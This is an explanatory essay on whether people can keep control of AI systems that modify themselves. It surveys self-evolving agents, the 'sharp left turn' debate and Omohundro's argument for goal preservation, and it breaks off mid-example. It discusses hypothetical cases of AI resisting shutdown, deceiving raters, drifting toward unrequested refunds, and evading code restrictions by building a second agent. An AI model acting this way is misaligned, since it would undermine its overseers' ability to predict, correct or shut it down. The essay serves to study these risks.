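# Human control over AI systems that modify themselves, compared with training on chosen scenarios

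## What developers decide in ordinary training, and what a self-modifying system decides for itself

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers choose examples or tasks and a way of scoring the network's output, and a training procedure automatically adjusts the weights until the scores are good enough. The developers then freeze the weights, test the result and decide whether to use it. This process is curated training, and it is how AI systems normally reach the public.

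Researchers have also built systems that take over parts of this work. Some write their own training problems, some keep notes that alter their later behaviour, and a few edit their own code or weights. Self-modification means any change to a system's weights, memory, tools, instructions or code that the system itself selects or writes. People who study it disagree about how much control humans give up by allowing it and whether humans can keep enough.

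### Training on chosen examples

A hypothetical assistant handles an office's email. For each message, it must answer, forward, archive, or ask a person. Staff mark the right action for each of 1,000 old messages. The developers then fine-tune a language model on these cases, which means they take a model already trained on a large body of general text and train it further on this narrower set of examples.

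The procedure needs a number for how wrong the network is, the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right action. If staff marked a message "ask a person" and the network gave that action a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

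θ' = θ − η∇L(θ, D)

Here θ is the weights, D is the 1,000 cases, L is the average loss on them, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. The procedure repeats this step many times. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, uses "learning" in this strict sense, to mean a model updating its weights. In this sense, a chatbot learns nothing lasting from being told it did a good job.

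Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of marked answers. The network produces an answer, a rule scores it, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The email developers might reward every reply that closes a conversation without a complaint. They would need fewer marked examples but would have to be sure that "no complaint" is what they want.

A thousand messages cannot cover every message the assistant will receive. Generalisation is how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations, and developers estimate it by holding some examples back. Suppose they keep another 200 marked messages out of training and the frozen assistant gets 190 of them right. If future mail resembles those 200 messages, the true success rate is probably within about three percentage points of 95%. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations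 a system trained on and those it later meets, and it makes this estimate unreliable. For example, the office might open a branch abroad and start receiving mail in another language. A distribution shift is self-generated when the system's own learning or actions cause it.

People made five decisions: which data or tasks to use, how to score the output, when to stop, how to test the frozen model, and whether to keep it. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) divide the work similarly into acquiring data, selecting it, updating the model, refining its answers and evaluating it. They aim to hand all these stages to the model.

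### From a fixed data set to a successor

A self-evolving agent differs from an ordinary one more in who runs the learning than in which algorithm is used. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, call this the "locus of autonomy" and contrast such agents with pipelines in which engineers curate the data and schedule the updates. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) similarly grades systems by "revision authority", the highest level at which an AI process can make changes on its own.

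The lowest level is the fixed data set. In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek made its small "distilled" models by fine-tuning existing open models on a fixed collection of worked answers from a larger model. Although a machine wrote much of the data, this was still curated training because the collection did not change in response to anything the small models did. Gao and colleagues exclude standard distillation from self-evolution for the same reason.

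In reinforcement learning, people choose the tasks and the model produces its own attempts at them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) learned to reason this way, using questions with checkable answers. Laboratories have since greatly scaled up this training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes their current bet as training on millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of environments. Developers do much of this work by hand, for example by building clones of Gmail and Slack in which a model can practise using office software.

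Self-made tasks were used earlier in games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in Go and chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. The rules of the game determined the winner, and the learning algorithm stayed fixed. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. Given a few of its own earlier tasks, the model writes a new one, for instance a short program with an input. Python runs the program, rejects it if it fails, and records the output as the right answer. The same model then has to predict the output. In other rounds it must recover a missing input or the program itself. Python checks the answer, and reinforcement learning trains the model both to set tasks and to solve them.

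The researchers didn't choose these tasks individually, but they wrote the rule that rewards the task-setter. If the solver's average success rate on a task is s, the reward is 1 − s, except that it drops to zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds. A task solved in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75, while one solved in seven out of eight earns 0.125. The researchers therefore still shaped the curriculum indirectly, by giving the highest rewards for problems the model could solve only rarely.

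All of this happens before release. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that a model's weights are static after release, and that whatever it picks up from examples in one conversation is gone before the next. A system can overcome this limit by changing its memory, its tools or its weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent, extracts strategies from its past attempts and consults them on later problems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a software fault. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a framework in which a model writes its own fine-tuning data and the directives for updating its weights.

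Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, went further by removing gradient descent. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python session that could read and overwrite its weights, and let it run itself up to 20 times. In their main protocol, the framework tested each finished edit once on reserved problems, and the model then submitted or withdrew it. Over eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best of these raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems that no session had seen.

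That gain is real but narrow. The edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of one type, and afterwards fewer answers ran out of space before finishing. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a machine-written news report, had found no independent replication ten days after the preprint appeared.

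People can lose control of a change that makes a system worse just as easily as of one that makes it better. In the same experiment, a smaller model with 9 billion weights, working without the reserved-problem check, submitted an edit that its own tests did not support, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates autonomy, which concerns who selects and carries out a revision, from effectiveness, which concerns what the revision achieves. The 9-billion model had a lot of autonomy, but its revision was not effective.

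Other systems rewrite the program around the model. The coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) modifies its own code, and an outer search process, which the agent cannot edit, picks which versions produce further ones. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a less constrained program, which can rewrite both the part of itself that solves tasks and the part that proposes modifications. The underlying language model stays frozen.

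The last step is a system that trains its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "We are not there yet", though the company already delegates a growing share of development to its models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research organisation of agents, people and automated tests rather than one program editing itself, so anyone who claims it exists has to say where humans are still involved. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model, does roughly that by rating AI autonomy in the project on a five-level scale. Experimentation and deployment reached level four, at which the AI plans and carries out work within objectives that people set. The design of the architecture and the learning algorithm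 was rated level two. These are the contributors' own ratings, but they suggest that a successor's design was still largely human work in that project.

| Step, with an example | Data or tasks | Score | Stopping point | Test | Keep or discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data set: DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, 2025 | People | People | People | People | People |
| Reinforcement learning on chosen tasks: DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | People choose the tasks; the model produces the attempts | People | People | People | People |
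| Self-made tasks: Absolute Zero Reasoner, 2025 | The model, within three task types that people defined | People write the formula; Python and the model's success rate supply the numbers | People | People | People |
| Learning after release, here through weights: Qwen3.5 27B, 2026 | People supply practice problems; the model picks among them | People | People set limits on time and trials | The model tests its edit; people test it again on unseen problems | The model submits or withdraws |
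| Rewriting one's own code: DGM-Hyperagents, 2026 | People | People | People set the number of rounds | People, on tasks hidden from the system | A fixed selection rule that people wrote |
| Training a successor: no complete example | The system | The system | The system | The system | The system |

Across the rows, the systems that can change more of themselves are not always the ones that make more of the decisions. DGM-Hyperagents can rewrite its whole program, but people keep all five decisions. Qwen3.5 made one small edit and decided for itself whether to submit it. A developer can therefore let a system change more of itself without giving it more of the decisions, or the reverse.

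Most published work stays well short of full autonomy. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that humans still audited the outcomes in nearly all of them, even where a machine generated the signal for improvement. They caution that the most advanced work probably happens in the leading laboratories, and outsiders see only what those laboratories choose to publish.

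### The update rule

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, who also measured a fall in safety scores after Absolute Zero's training, write self-evolution as a single rule:

θ' = f(θ, τ, r)

In this formula, θ covers everything about the agent that can change (its model, memory, tools and workflow), no longer just the weights. τ is the record of what the agent saw and did on a task, and r is the feedback, which may come from the environment or from the agent's own critique. The procedure f turns these into the next version, θ', which is updated by the same rule after the next task.

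Gradient descent on a fixed data set fits the same mould, with the chosen examples in place of τ. The difference lies in where the examples come from. Zhao and colleagues set out the training objectives side by side, and one can read the change off them. Write π for the model's behaviour under its current θ, and "~" for "drawn from":

- Fixed data set: task ~ D, answer ~ D
- Reinforcement learning on chosen tasks: task ~ D, answer ~ π
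- Self-made tasks: task ~ π, answer ~ π

On the first line, the training examples don't depend on θ, so a developer could in principle read all of them before training begins. On the second line, the developer can read the tasks in advance but not the model's attempts. On the third line, the developer can read neither in advance because the model produces both, and each change in θ alters the material for the next change. The data therefore already depend on the learner in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the boundary with self-modification is less sharp than the two names suggest. Developers in curated training also react to results, for example by finding better examples after a bad run, but there a person makes the changes and can decide to stop.

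The procedure f can change too. SEAL's designers fixed the template the model used to write its training data. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) let the model write the template, which gave it more control over the data and the training settings. When the model had an archive of past templates, its own templates performed nearly as well as the best human-designed one.

In *Hyperagents* the change to f mattered more. Zhang and colleagues first ran their system on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. When they moved only the part that proposes modifications to a new task, grading olympiad mathematics, 50 rounds of modification produced a grader that scored 0.62. With the original, unimproved part, the score stayed at zero. Along the way the system had written itself a performance tracker and a lasting memory. The test covered a handful of domains with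 fixed tasks and scoring, and the researchers do not claim that improvement speeds itself up without limit, but the results show that changes to f can affect later performance. *Defining AI-Native Systems* raises the resulting problem: "who checks the checker after it is rewritten?"

The email assistant can make the same transition. Its developers leave the weights frozen after the 1,000 cases but give it a text file of standing rules, which it reads before handling each message. Every evening it reviews the day's record (τ) and the users' thumbs up or down (r), then revises the file. One week it answers several suppliers without asking anyone, and the users approve, so it adds the rule "Answer known suppliers directly."

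The five decisions are quite different for this assistant. The data are whatever mail comes in and what the assistant did about it. Users supply the score, often in a hurry. There is no stopping point and no frozen version to test, because a rule takes effect on the next message. The assistant decides whether to keep a rule, unless someone opens the file and decides instead.

The rule also changes the feedback the assistant receives about it. Once the assistant answers suppliers directly, users see fewer drafts and have fewer chances to object, so more of the recorded exchanges contain no criticism. The assistant has caused a small distribution shift in its own data. Shao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a customer-service agent links refunds with good ratings in its memory and begins to offer refunds nobody asked for. If the assistant later adds the line "Treat silence as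 approval", it also changes f, because every later rule will be based on a different interpretation of the feedback.

### Control as prediction, detection and reversal

Control over an AI system that changes means that the people in charge can predict what a change will do, detect a bad change, and reverse it.

Developers who use curated training predict a model's behavior by testing the frozen model, and seldom by reading its weights. The 95% for the email assistant was such a prediction, and it applied to one fixed version and to mail like the test mail. After a new standing rule takes effect, the prediction no longer applies to messages the rule affects until somebody tests again. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, makes the point in commercial terms in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." He says a model that keeps learning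 could behave differently for different users. If f can also change, knowing how the system revises itself today is a weaker guide to how it will do so next month.

Detection requires a record of the changes and a person or test to examine them before they do damage. Zhang and colleagues logged every prompt, tool call and code change in their experiments, but still warn that such systems could evolve faster than people can audit them. Even a short change can be hard to interpret. A manager who reads "Answer known suppliers directly" can see the danger immediately. The best edit in Fan and colleagues' experiment was just as short, adding 0.5 to one setting throughout the network, but a person who reads it learns almost nothing about how the model will behave.

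Weights, code and rule files are all data, so anyone who saved the old copy can restore it. Restoring it does not undo what the system has already done, such as sending emails or paying a fraudster who posed as a known supplier. It is also not always clear how far back to go. If the supplier rule dates from March and the manager finds it in June, deleting it leaves three months of later rules in the file, and the assistant based those on feedback that the supplier rule had already reduced.

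## The view that open-ended learning carries a system beyond what its trainers chose

The supplier rule in the email assistant's file was a small change, and a manager who read it could see what was wrong. Some people are more pessimistic about systems that go on learning for months or years and arrive at ideas nobody gave them. They expect such a system's abilities to keep working in the new situations it creates, but doubt that its good behaviour will hold up as well.

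Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, lays out the argument for this view step by step, without relying on systems that edit their own code. In a reply to a reader, he points out that people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. An AI system might likewise go far beyond its training just by continuing to learn, even if its learning procedure never changes.

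### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes writes that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without receiving any new data. They produce ideas (generation), keep the ones that work (selection), and build further ideas on those (accumulation). Natural selection has the same structure. Mutations produce variants, some variants reproduce more than others, and later mutations build on the survivors.

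A system that only generates ideas soon fills up with nonsense unless a person sorts through its output. A system that generates and selects ideas but cannot accumulate them has to solve the same problem every time it comes up. Byrnes argues that an AI system, or a group of them, that does all three could go "arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge".

Much of the argument depends on what does the selecting. For AlphaZero, it was the rules of chess, which always give the correct result of a finished game. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check each step of a formal proof, play the same role in mathematics. But people developed mathematics for centuries without them, relying on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else one knows.

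Byrnes quotes a simpler account from Quintin Pope, an AI researcher and one of his main opponents. Pope argues that a system can teach itself in any field where it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones, because it can produce many outputs and train on the best. Byrnes accepts this but thinks it leaves out that the standard guiding the learning also improves, as it does when people who spend years on mathematics get better at judging mathematical ideas.

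Perfect outside checkers exist for chess and formal proofs, but not for law, military strategy or running a business. A loop that depended on such checkers would stay strongest in the narrow fields that have them, while one that ran on discernment could work in any field.

Byrnes calls the idea that new knowledge always requires new outside data "complete nonsense". Some scientists make far more progress than others from the same number of measurements, and he says that in his own field, neuroscience, the data needed to answer a question are often already in badly analysed papers. If he is right, a developer who monitored only an AI's experiments, training runs and computing budget could miss much of what it had worked out.

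Byrnes himself raises the objection that most fields without outside checkers have made little progress. He answers that this is partly true but greatly overstated. A reader of his post added the example of religion. Religious ideas change constantly, yet the best predictor of a person's religion is the one they were born into, so discernment seems to have little effect on what people believe. The example counts against the claim that discernment reliably leads to knowledge. It offers less reassurance about control, because a system that accumulated confident mistakes would also end up far from what its trainers chose.

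### Beliefs that the world corrects and goals that it does not

A successful loop changes the situations the learner faces. Early humans never had to choose whether to use contraception or play a video game, because neither existed. Byrnes describes human history as a huge self-generated distribution shift. Human abilities held up through it because the same way of finding things out works on subjects as different as seventeenth-century physics and modern biotechnology. He sees no similar reason for goals to hold up.

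Suppose the email assistant believes that a supplier delivers on Tuesdays. When the parcels arrive on Thursday, it has a reason to change that belief, whatever its goal. Now suppose the developers wanted it to handle mail well, but it learned to seek a thumbs up from the user instead. None of the mail it receives will show it that it has the wrong goal.

Training may not reveal that an assistant has learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. Suppose U is the developers' utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much they want it, and V is the one the assistant learned. Faced with an angry customer, the assistant can ask a person or answer directly. U scores these options 5 and 2, and V happens to give them the same scores. The assistant asks a person under either rule, so the loss is the same and gradient descent doesn't correct the difference. Months later,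 the assistant works out that it could promise an angry customer a refund and leave the accounts department to deal with it. V scores this new option 8, while U scores it 1. Real networks probably don't contain such a tidy rule, but the example shows how two goals can match on every training case and still differ once there are more options.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to kill everyone. He writes that when a belief is wrong, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". He argues that nothing similar corrects a system that behaves as intended on the test cases but would behave differently on a wider range. He concludes that a system's capabilities generalise further than its alignment, meaning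 the match between its goals and what its developers intended.

People can correct a system's goals, for example by marking the assistant down when they see it promising refunds. Yudkowsky addresses this elsewhere in the list, arguing that a human rating is an unreliable guide to whether an action was good because a system can also earn a high rating by deceiving or manipulating the rater. That is a serious problem if the system is able to fool its raters. If it isn't, ratings do correct its goals, at least in the cases that people look at. The asymmetry therefore shows that goals lack the automatic correction that beliefs get, but not that they will go wrong.

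Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares named the expected failure the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that an AI will become good at subjects far outside its training and that its alignment will fail to carry over. He compares good thinking to a well that many kinds of training slide into, because accurate beliefs and sound planning help with almost any task. In his view, a system's goals can vary independently of how well it thinks, and nothing comparable draws them towards what people want.

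Soares thinks growing ability will leave goals behind and also break some of the good behaviour, because a system can achieve almost any goal better if nobody switches it off. He gives the example of an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains its AI in video games to let certain characters remove it from play. The AI also answers moral questions well, and the company decides that alignment was easy. When the AI's abilities start to generalise, it keeps what it learned about not fooling itself, since that is useful everywhere, but loses its willingness to let people shut it down.

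Soares says that recursive self-improvement is one way for an AI to take the "sharp left turn" but that it isn't required, since humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. Byrnes uses the phrase for the change from AI without open-ended autonomous learning to AI with it. The word "sharp" can mislead, since he would bet on something more gradual than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. Yudkowsky expects many safeguards to fail at about the same time. By his rough timeline, early modern humans were 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise when they took up farming, and even that did not immediately break their alignment with evolution. The break came later, in a quick burst of technology that included contraception, so on this view a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence of how a system will behave later.

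That makes the prediction hard to test. Soares admits that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, and he calls this an inconvenient property of his model. He names some things that could change his mind, such as a better technical understanding of intelligence, or AI passing certain levels of ability without the turn, though he can't specify those levels in advance. Byrnes told a reader that current language models can't settle the question because the turn has not happened yet. Both positions are consistent, but the case then rests mainly on theory and on one historical example, the human species.

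### The story of Ev

Byrnes thinks the usual version of this example, in which evolution stands in for the AI developer, is a poor match for how people will build AGI. He replaces it with a story about a minor god called Ev, who designs humans by hand 100,000 years ago.

Ev wants each human to have high inclusive genetic fitness, which is success at passing on one's genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. She gives humans a powerful ability to learn during their lives and innate drives that work like the reward in reinforcement learning. For example, injuries hurt, and sugar tastes good to a hungry person. She tests her design on groups of humans in the Africa of that time, adjusts it, and finds that they behave roughly as she hoped. Then she leaves them alone and comes back in 2025.

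Much of what she finds would surprise her. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter in the sky. Others dislike parts of her design and change them, for instance by taking Ozempic to reduce their hunger. (Whether an AI agent would want to alter its own goals is a separate dispute.) She gave people a liking for novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, and now they explore invented worlds without leaving home. Byrnes sees a pattern in many of these changes: people have found things, such as ice cream, television and fentanyl, that trigger the drives she designed more directly than anything in her test environment could.

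Ev, the imagined designer of humans, never made them want genetic fitness itself. Byrnes remarks that if she had, people would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. This hardly mattered in her tests, because people who followed their drives had children anyway. It mattered much more once people could change their surroundings. More testing in the same environment would not have revealed how much, because the inventions that let people satisfy their drives without having children did not exist there.

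In the comparison with AI, Ev stands for the developer, the drives for the reward or other training signal, and a human lifetime of learning for the training. Her long absence stands for AI systems reaching conclusions and acting on them without people understanding and approving each step. Ev has designed many animals, and they sometimes surprise her, usually because the climate has changed or a new species has arrived. Occasionally an animal alters its own habitat, for example by digging so many holes that the soil changes. Humans have altered theirs on a scale she has never seen, and Byrnes expects that what they do over another 100,000 years would surprise her even more.

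The story makes a good case that a designer can specify every drive, test the result honestly, and still fail to predict what an open-ended learner will do. It does not settle how bad the surprise would be. If humans one day replaced their DNA with an artificial molecule that prevents cancer, Ev might be delighted or horrified, depending on whether she cared about DNA in particular or heredity in general. Byrnes says the reader can make up either answer because Ev is fictional.

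Readers of his post also pointed to things that had not changed. People still avoid pain, although the dangers now include cars. One reader suggested that "don't kill humans" would survive in the same way because it would be such a strong part of almost any AI's training. Nicotine spread through society, but society then largely turned against it, which Ev might have liked. These examples show that a distribution shift can leave some goals intact and that learners can correct some of their own bad habits, but a developer can't use them to predict which goals will last.

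Ev is also an unusually careless supervisor, since she never checks on her systems. Byrnes agrees that human developers could watch their systems much more closely, but he treats whether they could keep up with them as a separate question.

### Whether human evolution is evidence about AI training

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human example has a specific explanation that doesn't apply to AI. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Humans, however, can also pass on what they learn through culture.

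Pope supports the point with a rough calculation. Suppose a brain makes two learning updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. If culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still advances roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution. This assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one evolutionary update, which Pope thinks is conservative. On this account, human progress took off because people suddenly began to preserve much more of what they learned, and their brains did not need to improve much at the same time.

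Pope says AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. To repeat evolution's experience, they would have to build a learner inside their training process whose own reward did not include what they wanted, let it do about a billion times more learning than the outer process, and leave it completely unsupervised. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, a failure from which other carmakers have nothing to learn.

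He also rejects the claim that modern human behaviour shows goals failing to generalise. Each person learns from birth in their own surroundings, so ancient and modern people are more like two training runs of the same program on different data than like one program trained in ancient Africa and then moved to a modern city.

Quintin Pope says that once people understand why something happened to humans, and see that the cause is absent from AI, they should stop citing evolution about the pace of AI development at all. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects that this standard is too strict because it would exclude most arguments from past cases. A reader of Pope's post, yefreitor, objected that humans made a second great leap with farming and complex societies, long after culture had begun. If the start of culture explains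 only the first leap, something else must explain the second, and AI might share it.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AGI training to teach detailed lessons about it. He thinks a better comparison treats the genome as the program's code and a human life as the training run, which is why he invented Ev. But in his view, Pope explains only how humans pass on ideas, which belongs to generation, and neglects selection and accumulation. He also argues that the human takeoff was not a one-time release of wasted learning, because people are still repeating the loop and creating situations that nobody planned for.

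The Ev story avoids Pope's complaint about mechanism but keeps two of his conditions. Ev's drives never refer to what she wants, and she never supervises. By contrast, as one of Byrnes's readers pointed out, the training material for language models includes court judgments, thousands of philosophy books and long debates about how AI should behave, which describe human wishes in far more detail than a taste for sugar does. Byrnes replies that a good start does not settle whether the motivation will survive many rounds of new ideas and options.

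An agent that keeps its own notes moves some way towards Pope's conditions. If the email assistant revises its rules every evening and the developers review them every three months, it makes about 90 updates for each of theirs. That is far below a billion to one, and the assistant's language model has already learned a lot about what people want. The ratio would rise if the assistant revised its rules after every message or the developers reviewed them less often. The developers can see and change that ratio, which Ev could not do from Mount Olympus.

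The two sides disagree less about self-directed learning than the title of Pope's essay suggests. Pope doubts the sharp left turn but thinks AI progress could still speed up quickly, either because AI systems help with AI research or because they seek out and refine their own training data. He considers the second route riskier because it "allows strange feedback loops" that could lead an AI away from human values. He says most current models get their values and goals much more from their data than from their design.

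He still expects people to manage the risk. Training a model to act a certain way mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar circumstances, which is fairly predictable. The effects of training future models on the output of present ones are harder to predict. He also doubts that a system could get far in a new field without collecting data from it. Byrnes, who gives discernment much more credit, still disagrees. An experiment could help decide between them by letting a system refine its own data for many rounds and checking whether its skills and its behaviour towards people change together.

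Other critics accept the comparison with evolution but argue that evolution succeeded. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, measures its success by how many copies of human genes exist, and he puts humans at more than 10,000 times the score of a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence usually turned species away from reproduction, there should be traces of earlier intelligent species that built cities and then died out, but nobody has found any. In his view, it doesn't matter that people use contraception without thinking about their genes, because he judges evolution's success by the result.

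A reader disputed Cannell's measure with an example of two genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, but every copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. Gene A will spread until everyone has it, even if the species then dies out, while gene B will disappear. Evolution therefore favours genes that become relatively more common, but many people knowingly pass up chances to make their own genes more common. Cannell replied that this detail makes no difference to his point, because the disaster people fear from AI is a score of zero, and humans score above zero on any reasonable measure.

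Katja Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, also argues that people are "weirdly aligned with natural selection". A reader replied that this is true only if natural selection means something very broad, such as continuing to exist. The human example would then suggest that AI will be good at surviving, not that it will do what its developers wanted. Byrnes, who discusses both essays, grants that humans have not gone extinct and still have children, though in most countries fewer than the roughly 2.1 per woman needed to keep the population steady. He adds that technology is still changing human life, so it is too early for a final judgment.

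Cannell has a fair point about outcomes. If the feared result is extinction, a species of eight billion is a poor example of it. But control also includes being able to predict what a change will do, and a high score doesn't help much with that. An Ev who cared only about population size would be pleased with the modern world but would not have predicted it.

### How much of the loop AI systems had by 2026

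Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models did not have the full loop to any significant degree, though he acknowledged that newer developments might already have proved him wrong. He agreed that the models could produce ideas and often judge them sensibly, but said they lacked a way to make those judgements last. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and scientists can remove mistakes from the next edition of a textbook. A chatbot's corrections were lost when the conversation ended, unless developers trained the model on them.

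Agents with lasting memories have since weakened the claim. In *Hyperagents*, the memory and the improved method of proposing changes count as accumulation, although they are stored in code and notes rather than in weights. Qwen3.5's edits to its own weights do not count, because it never built on them.

The table compares several learners by the three parts of the loop.

| Learner | What it generates | What selects | Where results accumulate |
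|---|---|---|---|
| Human mathematicians | Ideas and proofs | Their own judgement, and other mathematicians' | Memory and textbooks |
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | The rules of the game | Weights |
| AI trained with Lean | Formal proofs | Lean | Weights |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Short programming tasks and answers | Python, and a reward formula that people wrote | Weights |
| DGM-Hyperagents | Changes to its own code | Tests and a selection rule that people wrote | Code and memory |
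| Email assistant (hypothetical) | Standing rules | Users' ratings, as the assistant interprets them | A text file |

All the real AI systems in the table can generate and accumulate. They differ from the mathematicians mainly in selection, where something outside the model makes the decision.

AI has come closest to the human case in mathematics. Byrnes noted in 2025 that no AI had yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own, and warned that this might not stay true. AI systems now produce new mathematics together with machine-checked proofs, so his remark is no longer a safe basis for scepticism. But a proof checker such as Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in. It can't check whether the statement is worth proving or captures what a mathematician had in mind. People develop that judgement through long practice, and it is part of what Byrnes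 calls discernment.

An outside checker gives people some control because they choose it and the system cannot change its verdict by arguing. It also tends to keep the new options within one field. A model that finds a clever lemma gains more ways to prove theorems but no new way to treat a customer. This would not reassure Byrnes much. He says his argument works whether selection comes from outside evidence, discernment or a mixture, and evolution got very far on outside evidence alone. Skills can also extend to problems the checker does not cover. Developers trained reasoning models on problems with known answers, hoping they would improve on others, and Byrnes accepts that to some extent they did, at least in science and mathematics.

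Outside feedback gives people much less control when it only roughly matches what they want. In Shao and colleagues' case of the customer-service agent that gave unrequested refunds, customers' ratings determined which behavior was reinforced. The agent didn't need discernment or great intelligence to depart from its owners' wishes, because doing so earned it higher ratings.

Clear evidence of the full loop would be a system that worked on a subject such as economics for a month, with no new data and no checker, and ended up knowing more than when it started, having thrown out some of its own earlier ideas. None of the AI systems in the table has shown that.

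## The view that a self-modifying agent keeps the goals it has

In Byrnes's story, people who take Ozempic alter one of the drives their designer gave them. An AI agent that can edit its own code could alter much more, including its goal. In his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable agent would usually leave its goal unchanged. By "drives" he means tendencies that will appear in advanced AI of any design unless its designers counteract them.

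If he is right, an agent could rewrite much of itself and still pursue its original goal. That would help developers who had chosen the goal well but hinder those who later wanted to change it.

### A new goal judged by the old one

Suppose an agent plans routes for a delivery firm, and its utility function counts parcels delivered. It could rewrite that function to count customer ratings instead. It expects to deliver 100 parcels tomorrow if it keeps its goal and 70 if it switches, because after switching it would have the drivers spend longer at each door. The agent evaluates the switch by its current goal, so it rejects the switch even though ratings would rise. It would accept an edit that kept the goal and improved the route planning, for an expected 110 parcels.

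Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist talked it into wanting to burn them, it would work against everything it had cared about. Changing an agent's goals affects all its later behaviour, so Omohundro expects capable systems to study their own workings and spell out their goals before they edit anything. He also thinks developers can't prevent self-modification by restricting access to the code, because an agent with a reason to change itself would look for a way around the restriction, perhaps by building a second agent to run the forbidden computation.

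He allows for some exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function to save storage if it expected never to need that part. A badly designed function might reward the agent for storing a particular number inside the function itself, and the agent would rewrite the function to do so. The most realistic exception involves threats. Suppose a rival firm keeps blocking the vans, so that the agent expects to deliver only 60 parcels a day. If the agent gave itself a desire for revenge and let the rival see this, the rival might back off. The agent might then expect to deliver 95 parcels, having lost five to occasional retaliation. Its present goal favors 95 over 60, so it changes the goal, and it may still want revenge after the rival is gone.

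What the utility function measures also matters. A chess program might keep a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. Omohundro says the program has no incentive to do this if its goal refers to games actually won.

### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. At each step, their model agent takes an action and also chooses the policy (its rule for picking actions) or the utility function it will use next. The model lets the agent make any change to itself at any time, which real systems can't do. This assumption makes a safety result stronger, because an agent that declines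 all harmful changes when every change is possible would also decline them when fewer are.

They compare three kinds of agent, which value a possible change as follows:

- Hedonistic: E_π[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]
- Ignorant: E_π[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]
- Realistic: E_π′[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

Here h₁ is the history after one step, h₂ the history after two, and so on. u₁ is the agent's present utility function, and u₂ is the one it will have after the next change. E is an average over what the agent thinks might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. With π, the agent assumes that the policy it is now evaluating will choose all its later actions, while with π′ it accounts for how a self-modification will change its actions.

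The delivery agent shows the difference. Suppose that, after switching to ratings, it would collect 120 rating points.

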